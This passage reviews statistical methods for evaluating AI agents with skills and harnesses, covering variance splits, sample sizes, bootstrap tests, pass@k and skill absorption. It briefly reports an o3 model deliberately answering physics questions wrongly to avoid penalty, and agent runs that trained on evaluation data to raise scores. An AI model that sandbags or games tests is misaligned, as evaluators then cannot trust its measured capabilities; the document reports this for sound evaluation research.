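Han and colleagues compared harnesses for each skill separately in SWE-Skills-Bench. With Kimi K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. The most extreme case was a statistical regression skill, which lowered the score by 18.6 points in Codex and raised it by 26.5 in Claude Code. They conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on the combination of model and harness.

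The count of 40 is weak evidence for this conclusion because chance alone could produce it. If none of the skills had any effect, random variation would give about half of them opposite signs in the two harnesses, or slightly fewer because some differences are exactly zero. Six skills had positive effects in all four combinations of model and harness, and five had negative effects in all four, while chance would give about six of each. Each requirement had only one run per arm, and neither result for the regression skill was statistically significant. Han and colleagues note that their plot of the two harnesses shows observed effects, not significant interactions.

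The skill for Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, is better evidence because the records show why its effect varied. The agents had to install the project's software before they could run its tests. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex did this on only four of ten requirements. With it, the agent did so on all ten, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three agents already installed the software on nine or ten requirements, so the skill had little to correct, and their scores changed by between −9.5 and +8.0 points.

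### Dividing the differences between agents

*Variance decomposition* estimates how much of the spread in agents' scores is associated with differences between models, and how much with differences between harnesses. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, did this for 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The method comes from item response theory, which testing experts use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together:

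log-odds of passing = constant + model + harness + pair − task difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. The pair term is whatever the separate model and harness terms don't explain. Each share is one term's variance divided by the combined variance of the model, harness and pair terms.

| Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
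| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. Suppose model A runs only in harness X, model B runs only in harness Y, and the first agent scores 20 points higher. The gap could come from the model or the harness, and the scores don't show which. The statistical method still divides the gap between model and harness, but for such runs the result depends mostly on the method's assumptions. If model A also runs in harness Y, testers can compare the two models in the same harness.

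Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on runs in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models. This left 10 models and 10 harnesses. The 95% intervals are wide, from 54% to 93% for the model's share and from 2% to 39% for the harness's.

The two sets of runs also contain different models, which affects the shares. Between the first row and the second, the estimated variance between models rose from 1.66 to 5.11, while the variance between harnesses fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the model's share would have been about 59% instead of 81%. The rise may come partly from separating models and harnesses properly and partly from a wider range of abilities among the 10 models. Terminal-Bench is stronger evidence for a large model share, because 29 of its 55 models appeared in more than one harness.

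A share of 81% describes differences among the agents in one group, not how much of any one agent's score came from its model. Adding some very weak models to the group would raise the model's share without changing how any existing agent works.

The pair term is small on average but can matter in particular cases. An agent from the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with it, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. The term also includes chance and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of the harness. Including two runs with faulty result files would have inflated the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. Teams choose their own combinations of model and harness, so Bulut doesn't interpret the shares as causal effects.

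*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) avoided the overlap problem by running every combination of five open models and five harnesses. Each combination attempted 107 medical tasks three times. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and variation between repeated runs for 18%.

These figures look different from Bulut's, partly because chance is counted separately. Chance also inflates the interaction. With this design, the variation between repeated runs would produce an apparent interaction of about 6% even if none existed, half of the reported 12%. Subtracting the expected effect of chance from each part and leaving out the variation between runs gives shares of roughly 77% for the model, 14% for the harness and 8% for the interaction, which is close to Bulut's result for the overlapping runs.

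The harness mattered more for some jobs, such as finding facts in long patient histories, where the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40% of the variance. Much of the difference came from whether agents submitted an answer at all. When Wang and colleagues compared harnesses on just the questions that agents in every harness had answered, average scores differed by 2 to 6 points in eight of ten cases. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points.

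A harness can also present its tools in a way that doesn't suit the model. In one test, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to search for a tool and then call it through a second command. The model often tried to call the tool by name instead, and the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on medical calculations, and the model used three times as many tokens for about the same score.

Bulut's study and the one by Wang and colleagues varied models and harnesses, but not skills. The small interactions they found therefore don't show that the interaction between models and skills is small. Measuring that would require running the same models with and without each skill, enough times to separate a real interaction from chance.

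### A small model with skills against a larger one without

Li and colleagues conclude from SkillsBench that smaller models with skills can match larger ones without them. For example, MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with skills, and GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% without them. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the data suggest that the two models did about equally well, but not that MiniMax did better.

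In OpenHands, GPT-5.4 Mini with skills scored 41.4% at $0.30 per run, while Claude Opus 4.7 without skills scored 42.1% at $10.99. A company that already has good skills for its tasks might therefore get similar results for about 3% of the price, though it would save less if it had to pay someone to write the skills.

Comparing a smaller model with skills to a larger one without them doesn't show that the smaller model has become as capable. When both had skills, GLM scored 58.4%, and its lead over MiniMax grew from 14.6 to 23.5 points. Opus scored 53.1% with skills, and its lead over GPT-5.4 Mini hardly changed, from 12.2 to 11.7 points. If skills made up for a weaker model when both models had them, they would narrow these gaps.

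Two models can also reach similar averages by passing different tasks. The smaller model may pass tasks where the skill supplies a method it lacks, and fail others that the larger model can do unaided. For work that has no skill, the relevant scores are 18.1% for MiniMax and 32.7% for GLM.

A weak model with a skill can beat a much stronger model without it if the skill contains a fact that no model could otherwise know. In the *SkillCenter* test with invented rules, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the correct skill easily beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 without it.

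## How many tasks and repeats a reliable estimate needs

Many of the gains and losses described so far amount to a difference of a few runs, and repeating the experiment could reverse them. An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next by chance, and a different selection of tasks would have produced a different average.

### Repeated runs and different tasks

To measure the variation between runs, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two harnesses at two settings for sampling randomness. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The highest and lowest pass rates for the same combination were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Results varied even at the least random setting. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with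 "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

These pass rates, measured on 500 tasks, typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Random variation averages out less over fewer tasks, so the standard deviation on 87 similar tasks would be about 1.5 × √(500/87) = 3.6 points.

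The choice of tasks also adds noise. Pairing, which means running the same tasks with and without skills, cancels differences in difficulty but not differences in how much the skills help. In SkillsBench, ten tasks gained an average of 67 points and the other 77 about 10. Even if all the tasks within each group had gained equally, the gains would have a standard deviation of about 18 points. As an estimate for other tasks of the same kind, the 16.6-point average gain therefore has a 95% margin of error of at least 1.96 × 18/√87 = 3.8 points, however many times each task is repeated. With only four such tasks, the margin would be about 18 points.

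### Sample size for a gap of 8.9 points

In the security exercises that Chacko and colleagues reanalysed, agents passed 35 of 45 runs with minimal guidance and 39 of 45 with the fullest. If all the runs are independent, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.778 × 0.222/45 + 0.867 × 0.133/45) = 1.96 × 0.080 = 0.157

The gap is therefore 8.9 ± 15.7 points, which gives the published interval of −6.8 to +24.6.

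To plan a better experiment, testers need to choose its *power*, the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In a normal distribution, 80% of estimates lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true value. For 80% power, the true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for the number of runs per arm gives

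n = 2.8² × (0.778 × 0.222 + 0.867 × 0.133) / 0.0889² ≈ 287

With 45 independent runs per arm, an experiment would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a true gap of 8.9 points. Detecting that gap reliably would take more than six times as many runs per arm. If the true gap were half as large, the required number of runs would roughly quadruple.

### Why repeats can't replace tasks

Running each of the 15 security exercises 19 times would produce 285 runs per arm, but those runs wouldn't all be independent. If an exercise is easy, the agent will pass it nearly every time, and the later runs add little. More repeats would give a more precise estimate of how much the guidance helps on those 15 exercises, but wouldn't show whether the exercises are typical.

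For N tasks with R repeats per arm, the variance of the average uplift is

[V + (W₀ + W₁)/R] / N

V is the variance of the true uplift between tasks, and W₀ and W₁ are the variances between runs of the same task without and with the skill. Repeats shrink only the second part. In this invented example, the standard deviation is 20 points between tasks and 35 points between runs in each arm:

| Design | Runs per arm | Margin of error |
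|---|---|---|
| 15 tasks, 3 repeats | 45 | ±17.7 points |
| 15 tasks, 30 repeats | 450 | ±11.1 points |
| 150 tasks, 3 repeats | 450 | ±5.6 points |

Even with unlimited repeats, 15 tasks would leave a margin of about 10 points.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with five tasks and three repeats. Averaging each task's repeats left five paired observations and a t statistic of 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance. Treating the repeats as 15 independent pairs would have lowered the threshold to about 2.14, so a difference could have looked significant only because each task counted three times.

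Repeating runs is the right way to make an estimate more reliable when only the tested tasks matter, as for a company with one recurring job. More repeats are needed when the agents being compared are more similar. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) recommends about five runs, based on scientific tasks that required agents to operate specialist software. Differences between setups explained 46% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts, and differences between repeated runs of the same setup explained the rest. Averaging five runs would raise the share explained by the setups to 5 × 0.46 / (1 + 4 × 0.46) = 81%. But these setups were very different, with instructions ranging from none to a full recipe, so more similar agents would need more than five runs to reach the same share.

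Telling similar agents apart takes far more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program for predicting flight delays, running each of six harness-model pairings 52 times. When they compared three-run averages for two pairings with the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that detecting the largest differences they observed between harnesses running the same GLM model would take 39 to 113 runs per harness.

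### Resampling the tasks

The *paired bootstrap* that Dong and colleagues plan to use for SkillBuffBench treats the task as the unit instead of the run. With four tasks and three repeats in each arm, the procedure is:

1. Average the three scores for each task in each arm.
2. Draw four tasks at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks may appear more than once and others not at all.
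3. Average the scores of the drawn tasks in each arm, using the same draw for every arm, and subtract to get the uplift.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 uplifts.
5. Sort them and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Using the same draw of tasks for every arm preserves the pairing, because each hard task then counts equally often in the scores with and without skills. The resampling uses existing scores, so it requires no new runs.

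Even with 10,000 draws, a bootstrap over four tasks can produce only 7!/(4! × 3!) = 35 distinct combinations. Suppose the uplifts on the four tasks are 0, 10, 20 and 50 points, an average of 20. The bootstrap interval runs from 5 to 40, which suggests a real gain. A standard t-interval, which allows for the small sample but assumes roughly normal uplifts, runs from −14 to +54.

The bootstrap can also give too many false alarms. If all four tasks improve, even slightly, every resample shows a gain and the interval can't include zero. If the skill is useless and each task's score is equally likely to rise or fall, all four would move in the same direction in one experiment out of eight, so the false-alarm rate would be at least 12.5% rather than 5%.

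The method works better with more tasks. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, applies it to 65 tasks with five runs each and distinguishes 45 of 55 pairs of agents.

### The sign-flip test and 98 skills

Han and colleagues tested each of the 98 skills in SWE-Skills-Bench by averaging the change in score on each of the skill's ten requirements across the four agents, then applying a *sign-flip test* to the ten averaged changes. If the skill has no effect, each change could equally well have had the opposite sign. The p-value is therefore the proportion of all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs that give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. If all ten changes are positive, only the original combination and its exact reverse are as extreme, so p = 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

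Han and colleagues called a skill helpful or harmful if p was below 5%. If none of the 98 skills had any effect, that rule could still produce up to 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 false findings on average. They found six, so the number of significant results is weak evidence that any skill had an effect.

They report no correction for testing so many skills. Two other statistical tests identified the same six, which suggests that the choice of test didn't matter, but this doesn't correct for the number of skills tested. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05%. No skill could have passed, because the lowest possible p-value with ten requirements is 0.2%. Each skill would have needed at least 12 requirements to have any chance of passing.

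The expected number of false findings is probably somewhat below 4.9, because many of the changes were exactly zero and have no sign to flip. A skill with fewer than six non-zero changes can't reach p < 5%. When Han and colleagues tested each skill separately for each agent, only 6 of 392 results were significant, although up to about 20 would be expected by chance. Averaging across agents leaves fewer zeros, so the main test's false-positive rate is probably closer to the nominal 5%.

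Consistency across agents also helps to separate the six skills. The Viper skill helped all four agents and the asyncio skill hurt all four, each time by at least 10 points. The fastapi-patterns skill raised the average by 3.2 points, but it helped only two agents and made the other two slightly worse. Retesting only these six skills on new requirements would need a much milder correction.

### Comparing two uplifts

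Whether a skill helps one model more than another is harder to establish than whether it helps at all. An uplift combines the noise of two pass rates, and a difference between two uplifts combines the noise of four. If each pass rate has an independent standard error s, then

standard error of one uplift = √2 × s

standard error of the difference between two uplifts = √4 × s = 2s

In SkillsBench, each pass rate has a margin of about 6 points, which grows to about 8.5 points for one uplift and 12 for the difference between two. The uplifts of GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 differ by 8.9 points, which is within the 12-point margin. The true margin could be smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks and may have improved on many of the same ones.

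Measuring the difference between two uplifts as precisely as a single uplift takes four times as many runs in total, because there are four arms instead of two and each needs twice as many runs. The difference is also often smaller than the uplifts. Detecting a difference half the size of a single uplift, with the same power, takes 16 times as many runs as detecting that uplift.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka provide a real example, although they upgraded the model instead of adding a skill. They scored each flight-delay program by how often it ranked a late flight above an on-time one, where guessing would score 50%. With 47 to 52 valid runs per arm, the larger model raised the score by 1.52 points in the pi harness and 0.55 in OpenCode, each with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The difference between the two gains was 0.97 points, with a margin of about 0.6, so it is statistically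 significant. However, pi's advantage was no longer clear when they tested the same programs on flights from a later year.

### Success on every attempt or on any attempt

An average pass rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. These two invented agents both average 50%:

| Agent | Passes at least once in three attempts | Passes all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks and never the others | 50% | 50% |
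| Has an even chance on every task | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k and the chance of succeeding every time as pass^k. With c successes in m runs of a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. Six successes in ten runs give a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 17%. Results are comparable only for the same k, because a larger k raises pass@k and lowers pass^k.

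The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be large. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes or never. Sorting tasks this way could show whether a skill makes an agent more consistent or lets it solve new tasks. Dong and colleagues will report both measures for three attempts, but they have only four tasks, so each measure can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

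Success on at least one of several attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. In the flight-delay study, keeping the best valid program from three attempts raised the median score by 0.81 points, almost as much as the average gain of 0.91 from the larger model. But the seven highest-scoring runs all broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the evaluation data, so choosing by score alone would have favoured those runs.

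### When more tasks don't help

More tasks reduce only the noise that comes from tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which combines nine agent benchmarks with two or three harnesses each. They estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = M / [M + MT/t + MH/h + E/(t × h)]

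M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. MT measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, and MH measures how much it changes from harness to harness. E is the remaining noise, t is the number of tasks and h is the number of harnesses. As t grows, the terms with MT and E shrink toward zero, but MH/h stays the same.

Suppose M = 1, MT = 1, MH = 2 and E = 3.3. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability is 0.49. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.50, while six harnesses with 50 tasks would raise it to 0.73.

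The leaderboard shows a similar pattern. Its benchmarks ranked pairs of model and harness with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but ranked models alone with a reliability of 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

A variety of tasks helps more when ranking models across many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks across all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000. These projections are uncertain because each benchmark had so few harnesses. Reliability also depends on which models are compared, since models of similar ability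 are harder to rank.

Hardy and colleagues didn't vary skills, but the same reasoning applies to uplift. Running a thousand tasks in one harness would give a precise estimate of uplift in that harness but leave it unknown in others. SkillBuffBench has the opposite limitation. It covers many models and harnesses but only four tasks, so its results can't establish whether the same skills would help on other tasks.

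## What each comparison allows one to say about capability

Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 42.1% and 61.2% on SkillsBench, depending on its harness and skills. A claim about what the model can do is therefore incomplete unless it includes the harness and skills the model had.

### Matching the claim to the arm

| Arm | What the score supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, without tools or skills | How often the model answers correctly from its training, given this prompt | That it lacks an ability it didn't show, or how it would perform as an agent |
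| Tools but no skills | How often the model succeeds in this harness with these tools | What the model contributes by itself, or what it could do with better instructions |
| Curated skills | How well the agent does once somebody has supplied suitable know-how | That the model already had the know-how, that users will find such skills, or that no agent could do better |
| Registry search | How well the agent does with what it finds in this registry on this date | How good the registry's best skills are, or how the agent would do later |

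A success tells us more about capability than a failure does. If an agent passes a task without cheating or leakage, that combination of model, harness, tools and skills can do the task. An agent may fail a task that it could have passed with a different prompt or skill, or because the model didn't try. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would be penalised.

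The first arm comes closest to measuring the capability in the model's weights, but it is a poor guide to what an agent will do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts benchmarks by what they let the agent use: text only, a fixed set of tools, a broad set of tools, or planning with lasting memory. It notes that a model may be safe when it can only write text but unsafe once it has tools. The scheme has no separate class for skills, although they could change the results in all four classes.

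People often treat the curated arm as the most that skills could add. It usually beats a registry search, but it isn't a strict ceiling:

- Some curated skills do harm. Li and colleagues list losses on nine tasks that add up to 44.7 points. Leaving out the skills for just those tasks would have raised the average over all 87 by 44.7/87 = 0.5 points, though only with hindsight, and some of the losses may be chance.
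- Agents don't always open the skills. In Liu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.2 points higher when told to load them all.
- Somebody may write a better skill, or a registry may already contain one. Guo and colleagues raised scores by 4.8 points just by tagging parts of expert-written skills and telling the agent to follow them.
- Another harness may get more out of the same skills, as Claude Code did with Opus 4.7.

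### Whether the source of a gain matters for risk

Suppose an agent can carry out a harmful task only with a skill that anyone who can run the model can also download and install. The harm is the same whether the know-how is in the model's weights or in the skill, so it seems that only the performance of the whole system should count.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators should measure how much a model increases a user's capacity to cause harm, not only whether it produces dangerous content. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) discuss the related objection that crediting either the model or the harness alone is a category error, because people deploy them together. They accept this as a description of deployment, but reply that anyone comparing models has to isolate the model's contribution.

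The whole-system argument is right when an evaluator wants to know whether someone could use a model to do a dangerous task. The relevant score is then the best that a determined user could achieve with everything available. It would be a mistake to call a model safe because it failed without skills if a public skill lets it succeed.

But deciding what to do about the risk requires more than the total. In this invented example, a person attempts a harmful task with different kinds of help:

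| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10% | 30% |
| With the model | 35% | 60% |

The model and the skill together add 50 points. If the skill is already public, releasing the model adds 30 points, from 30% to 60%. If the model is already public, publishing the skill adds 25 points, from 35% to 60%. The developer needs the 30-point figure and the registry needs the 25-point figure, and neither can work it out from the 60% alone.

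Knowing the split also helps predict whether removing a skill would reduce the risk. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested removal on 81 ordinary SkillsBench tasks with the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Deleting every skill lowered the average score by 19.1 points (95% interval 11.3 to 27.0), but deleting 18 skills that the model appeared not to need made no detectable difference. Deleting a dangerous skill would likewise achieve little if the model could manage without it. Even if the model needed the skill, copies could remain available elsewhere, since half the files in the *GitSkills* collection are exact duplicates.

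The source of an ability also affects how it spreads. Anyone can give a skill to another model, including an open one that its developer can no longer restrict. An ability that exists only in one model's weights spreads when someone copies the weights or trains another model to have the same ability. But a skill that helps one model may not help another. Li and colleagues note that Claude models were trained with awareness of the Agent Skills format, which may make them better at using skills, an advantage that wouldn't transfer with the skill.

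Responsibility is harder to settle because, when a task requires both a capable model and a particular skill, there is no unique way to divide credit or blame between them. Comparing the arms can still show who could have prevented the harm. If the agent is dangerous only with the skill, the skill's author and the registry could have withheld it. If the agent does as well without the skill, withholding it would not have prevented the harm, and attention should shift to the model's developer and whoever deployed it.

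Finally, the split shows which results will go out of date. The no-skills score of a fixed model in a fixed harness should stay roughly the same, but the registry score may shift because the registry keeps growing and changing. An evaluator who kept the arms separate could repeat only the registry arm.

### When a later model no longer needs the skill

Later models may learn what skills once supplied, which is called *absorption* or internalisation. If this happens, the baseline rises and the skill adds less, so a current model's score with curated skills may be an early indication of how a future model will score without them.

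Developers can try to bring this about deliberately. *SKILLC* (2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks while tracking its success with and without skills. As the gap narrowed, it withdrew the skills for one type of task after another, until none of the six had any. But the agent was also practising the tasks, so the narrowing gap doesn't prove that it learned from the skills' text. *SkillCore* (2026) gives a practical reason for training skills into the weights: only 3.2% of the runs it collected included a successful skill load followed by further actions.

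Some skills are unlikely to become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* distinguishes skills that help Claude do something it can't do reliably from those that record how a team wants its work done. A future model might learn to create better documents, but it can't learn a company's private procedures from public training data.

A small uplift is not enough to identify absorption, as these three cases from Wang and colleagues show:

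| | Without the skill | With the skill | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill works | Low | High | Large |
| The model has absorbed the skill | High | High | About zero |
| Neither the model nor the skill is good enough | Low | Low | About zero |

One study tested 1,251 public skills on four open models, using tasks that another model wrote for each skill. After the tasks were screened, Qwen3.6-27B had perfect scores both with and without the skill for 82 skills and scored zero both ways for 18, so the uplift was zero for all 100. One published rule discards a skill if its effect is less than 10 points in either direction. With one task per skill, that rule discarded 57.5% of the skills in the last row of the table, where the model still couldn't do the job.

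Wang and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the model's score without the skill. A high score could just mean that the task was too easy to require the skill, so they take it as evidence that the model doesn't need the skill only if the skill helped another model on the same task. Nearly half of Qwen's high scores didn't meet this condition. For 37% of skills, at least one of the four models apparently didn't need the skill and another did.

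Testing each skill with one task gives only a rough answer, because unaided scores on two tasks for the same skill had a correlation of just 0.41. The study also can't show when or how a model acquired an ability, so some of the "absorbed" skills may contain things the models knew before anyone wrote those skills.

SkillsBench includes two successive Claude models in the same harness, OpenHands, and their results look like absorption:

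| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without skills | 42.1% | 45.7% | +3.6 points |
| With skills | 53.1% | 54.1% | +1.0 point |
| Uplift | 11.1 points | 8.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Runs that opened a task's skill | 74.3% | 83.9% | +9.6 points |
| Tokens per run without skills | 1.8 million | 2.9 million | +1.1 million |

With Opus 4.8, the baseline rose but the uplift fell. The model opened the skills more often, so neglecting them doesn't explain its smaller gain. Having less room to improve doesn't explain it either, because the normalised gain also fell, from 19.1% to 15.5%.

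However, two rows aren't enough to establish absorption. Each pass rate comes from 261 runs and has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the change in uplift is −2.7 ± 12 points. The baseline's 3.6-point rise is also well within its margin of about 8.5 points. If all runs were independent, detecting a true change of 2.7 points with 80% power would take more than 10,000 runs for each of the four pass rates.

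Other explanations are possible. Opus 4.8 used about 65% more tokens without skills, so it may have done better by working longer. Its training data could also have included SkillsBench's public tasks or skills. That would be a kind of absorption, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned the wider subject. From MiniMax M2.7 to M3, by contrast, the baseline and the uplift both rose, the baseline from 18.1% to 29.7% and the uplift from 16.8 to 23.3 points.

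A stronger test would examine individual tasks. If Opus 4.8 absorbed the skills, its baseline should have risen mostly on tasks where the skills helped Opus 4.7, and it should use the methods they taught even in runs without them. Testers would also need new tasks that require the same methods, to rule out memorised answers.

### How evaluators handled this in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators were adding tools and better prompts to models before the Agent Skills format existed. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research finding that such techniques can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *Elicitation* means trying to get the best performance a trained model is capable of.

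The Institute mainly wants to avoid underestimating dangerous abilities, so it tests models with command lines, internet access and elaborate harnesses. This favours measuring the whole system, but the protocol also calls for a suitable baseline, so the effect of the added help can still be seen. It recommends considering what attackers with different levels of skill, subject knowledge and computing power could do. For skills, that might mean one arm for a novice who installs whatever a registry offers, and another for an expert who can write the missing instructions.

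The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares the best models in a basic harness with the best agents on the SWE-bench software tasks. The agents' advantage was largest in late 2024, when better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, but the Institute can't tell whether this is because harnesses now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or harness development lags behind the models. It also reports that new models in a basic harness have historically failed to match even the previous generation's best agents. If the same is true of skills, it may take more than one generation for models to do without skills what earlier models did with them.

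METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found little difference between harnesses in a more controlled test. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the developers' own harnesses with METR's general ones. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR resampled the results to see how often each harness gave the longer time horizon. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple harness in 50.7% of samples, almost exactly what chance would give. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and quadrupling the token limit for Opus in Claude Code barely changed its result.

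These results support METR's choice of harness for those two models, though several newer generations have since replaced them. They don't rule out a modest difference between harnesses, and they don't show how much a library of skills would have added. Some of the developers' work on their harnesses may also not help in automated tests. For instance, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help when there was no user to respond.

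People still disagreed about METR's methods after the test. In the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, outside critics complained that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex and so misses real improvements. A commenter pointed out that METR had tested both.

Outside evaluators also depend on what developers tell them. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for risks such as the automation of AI research, it relied partly on its own results and the model's reasoning records, and partly on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected capabilities, how OpenAI had elicited them and what the model had access to. An outsider can't fully check such a judgement without the same information.

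### What a report should disclose

The more the harness affects the score, the more readers need to know about it, but the results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on the size of this effect. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 software tasks, twice each. Changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses across eight scientific fields. In their statistical model, the base model's reasoning ability, measured in separate tests, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%.

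The results are compatible because, as with Bulut's figures, the shares depend on which models and harnesses the researchers compare. Zhang and colleagues picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, then designed harnesses that ranged from a minimal one to one with self-checks and automatic recovery. Ríos-García and colleagues used models as far apart as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two fairly standard harnesses. Zhang and colleagues also found six cases in which two models swapped ranks when the harness changed, but three of these depend on a half-point gap, which is one run out of 200.

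They propose that every agent benchmark result should come with a *harness card*, a structured description of the harness in seven layers. The card has no specific fields for skill texts or the date of a registry, but it could easily include them:

| Layer | Examples of what the card asks for | What to add for skills |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, time and step limits | Token and cost limits, and actual use in each arm |
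| Tool | Tool list, descriptions and error format | Scripts supplied by skills |
| Context | Context limit, retrieval method and memory | Skill texts or hashes, and how the harness displays and loads them |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries and stopping rule | Any instruction to use skills or search for them |
| Observability | Logs, and whether others can audit failures | Search queries, results and loading rates |
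| Verification | Output checks and self-checking | Whether skills add their own checks |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | Which registries the agent could reach, and on what date |

The report also needs the exact versions of the model, harness and verifier, the arms, and the number of tasks and repeats in each, because small differences between arms can affect the comparison. In SkillsBench's test of self-generated skills, Claude Code ran at its "max" effort setting, while the baseline runs used "high". The extra effort should have helped if it had any effect, so it probably doesn't explain why the self-generated skills did worse. Readers can judge this only because Li and colleagues disclosed the difference in settings.

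A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small edit to the file changes the code. Publishing hashes lets other researchers check that they have the same skill files, but they can't recover the files from the hashes if the originals disappear. Publishing the full text is therefore better unless it is confidential or dangerous. In that case, testers could publish the hash and keep the text for authorised reviewers.

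How often an agent opens its skills helps explain a weak result. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened a task's skill in only 54% of its SkillsBench runs. It passed 68.7% of the runs in which it opened the skill, compared with 52.8% of all runs. This suggests that opening skills more often might have helped, although the agent may have opened them mainly on easier tasks. Testers should publish the rate at which agents open skills alongside the pass rate.

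Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop someone from choosing a harness to get the result they want. Skills can be chosen the same way. A developer could try 20 sets of skills and publish a complete, accurate card for the one with the highest score, or the one with the lowest score to make a model look less dangerous. Testers should therefore report how many setups they tried and how they chose among them, and ideally confirm the chosen setup on new tasks.
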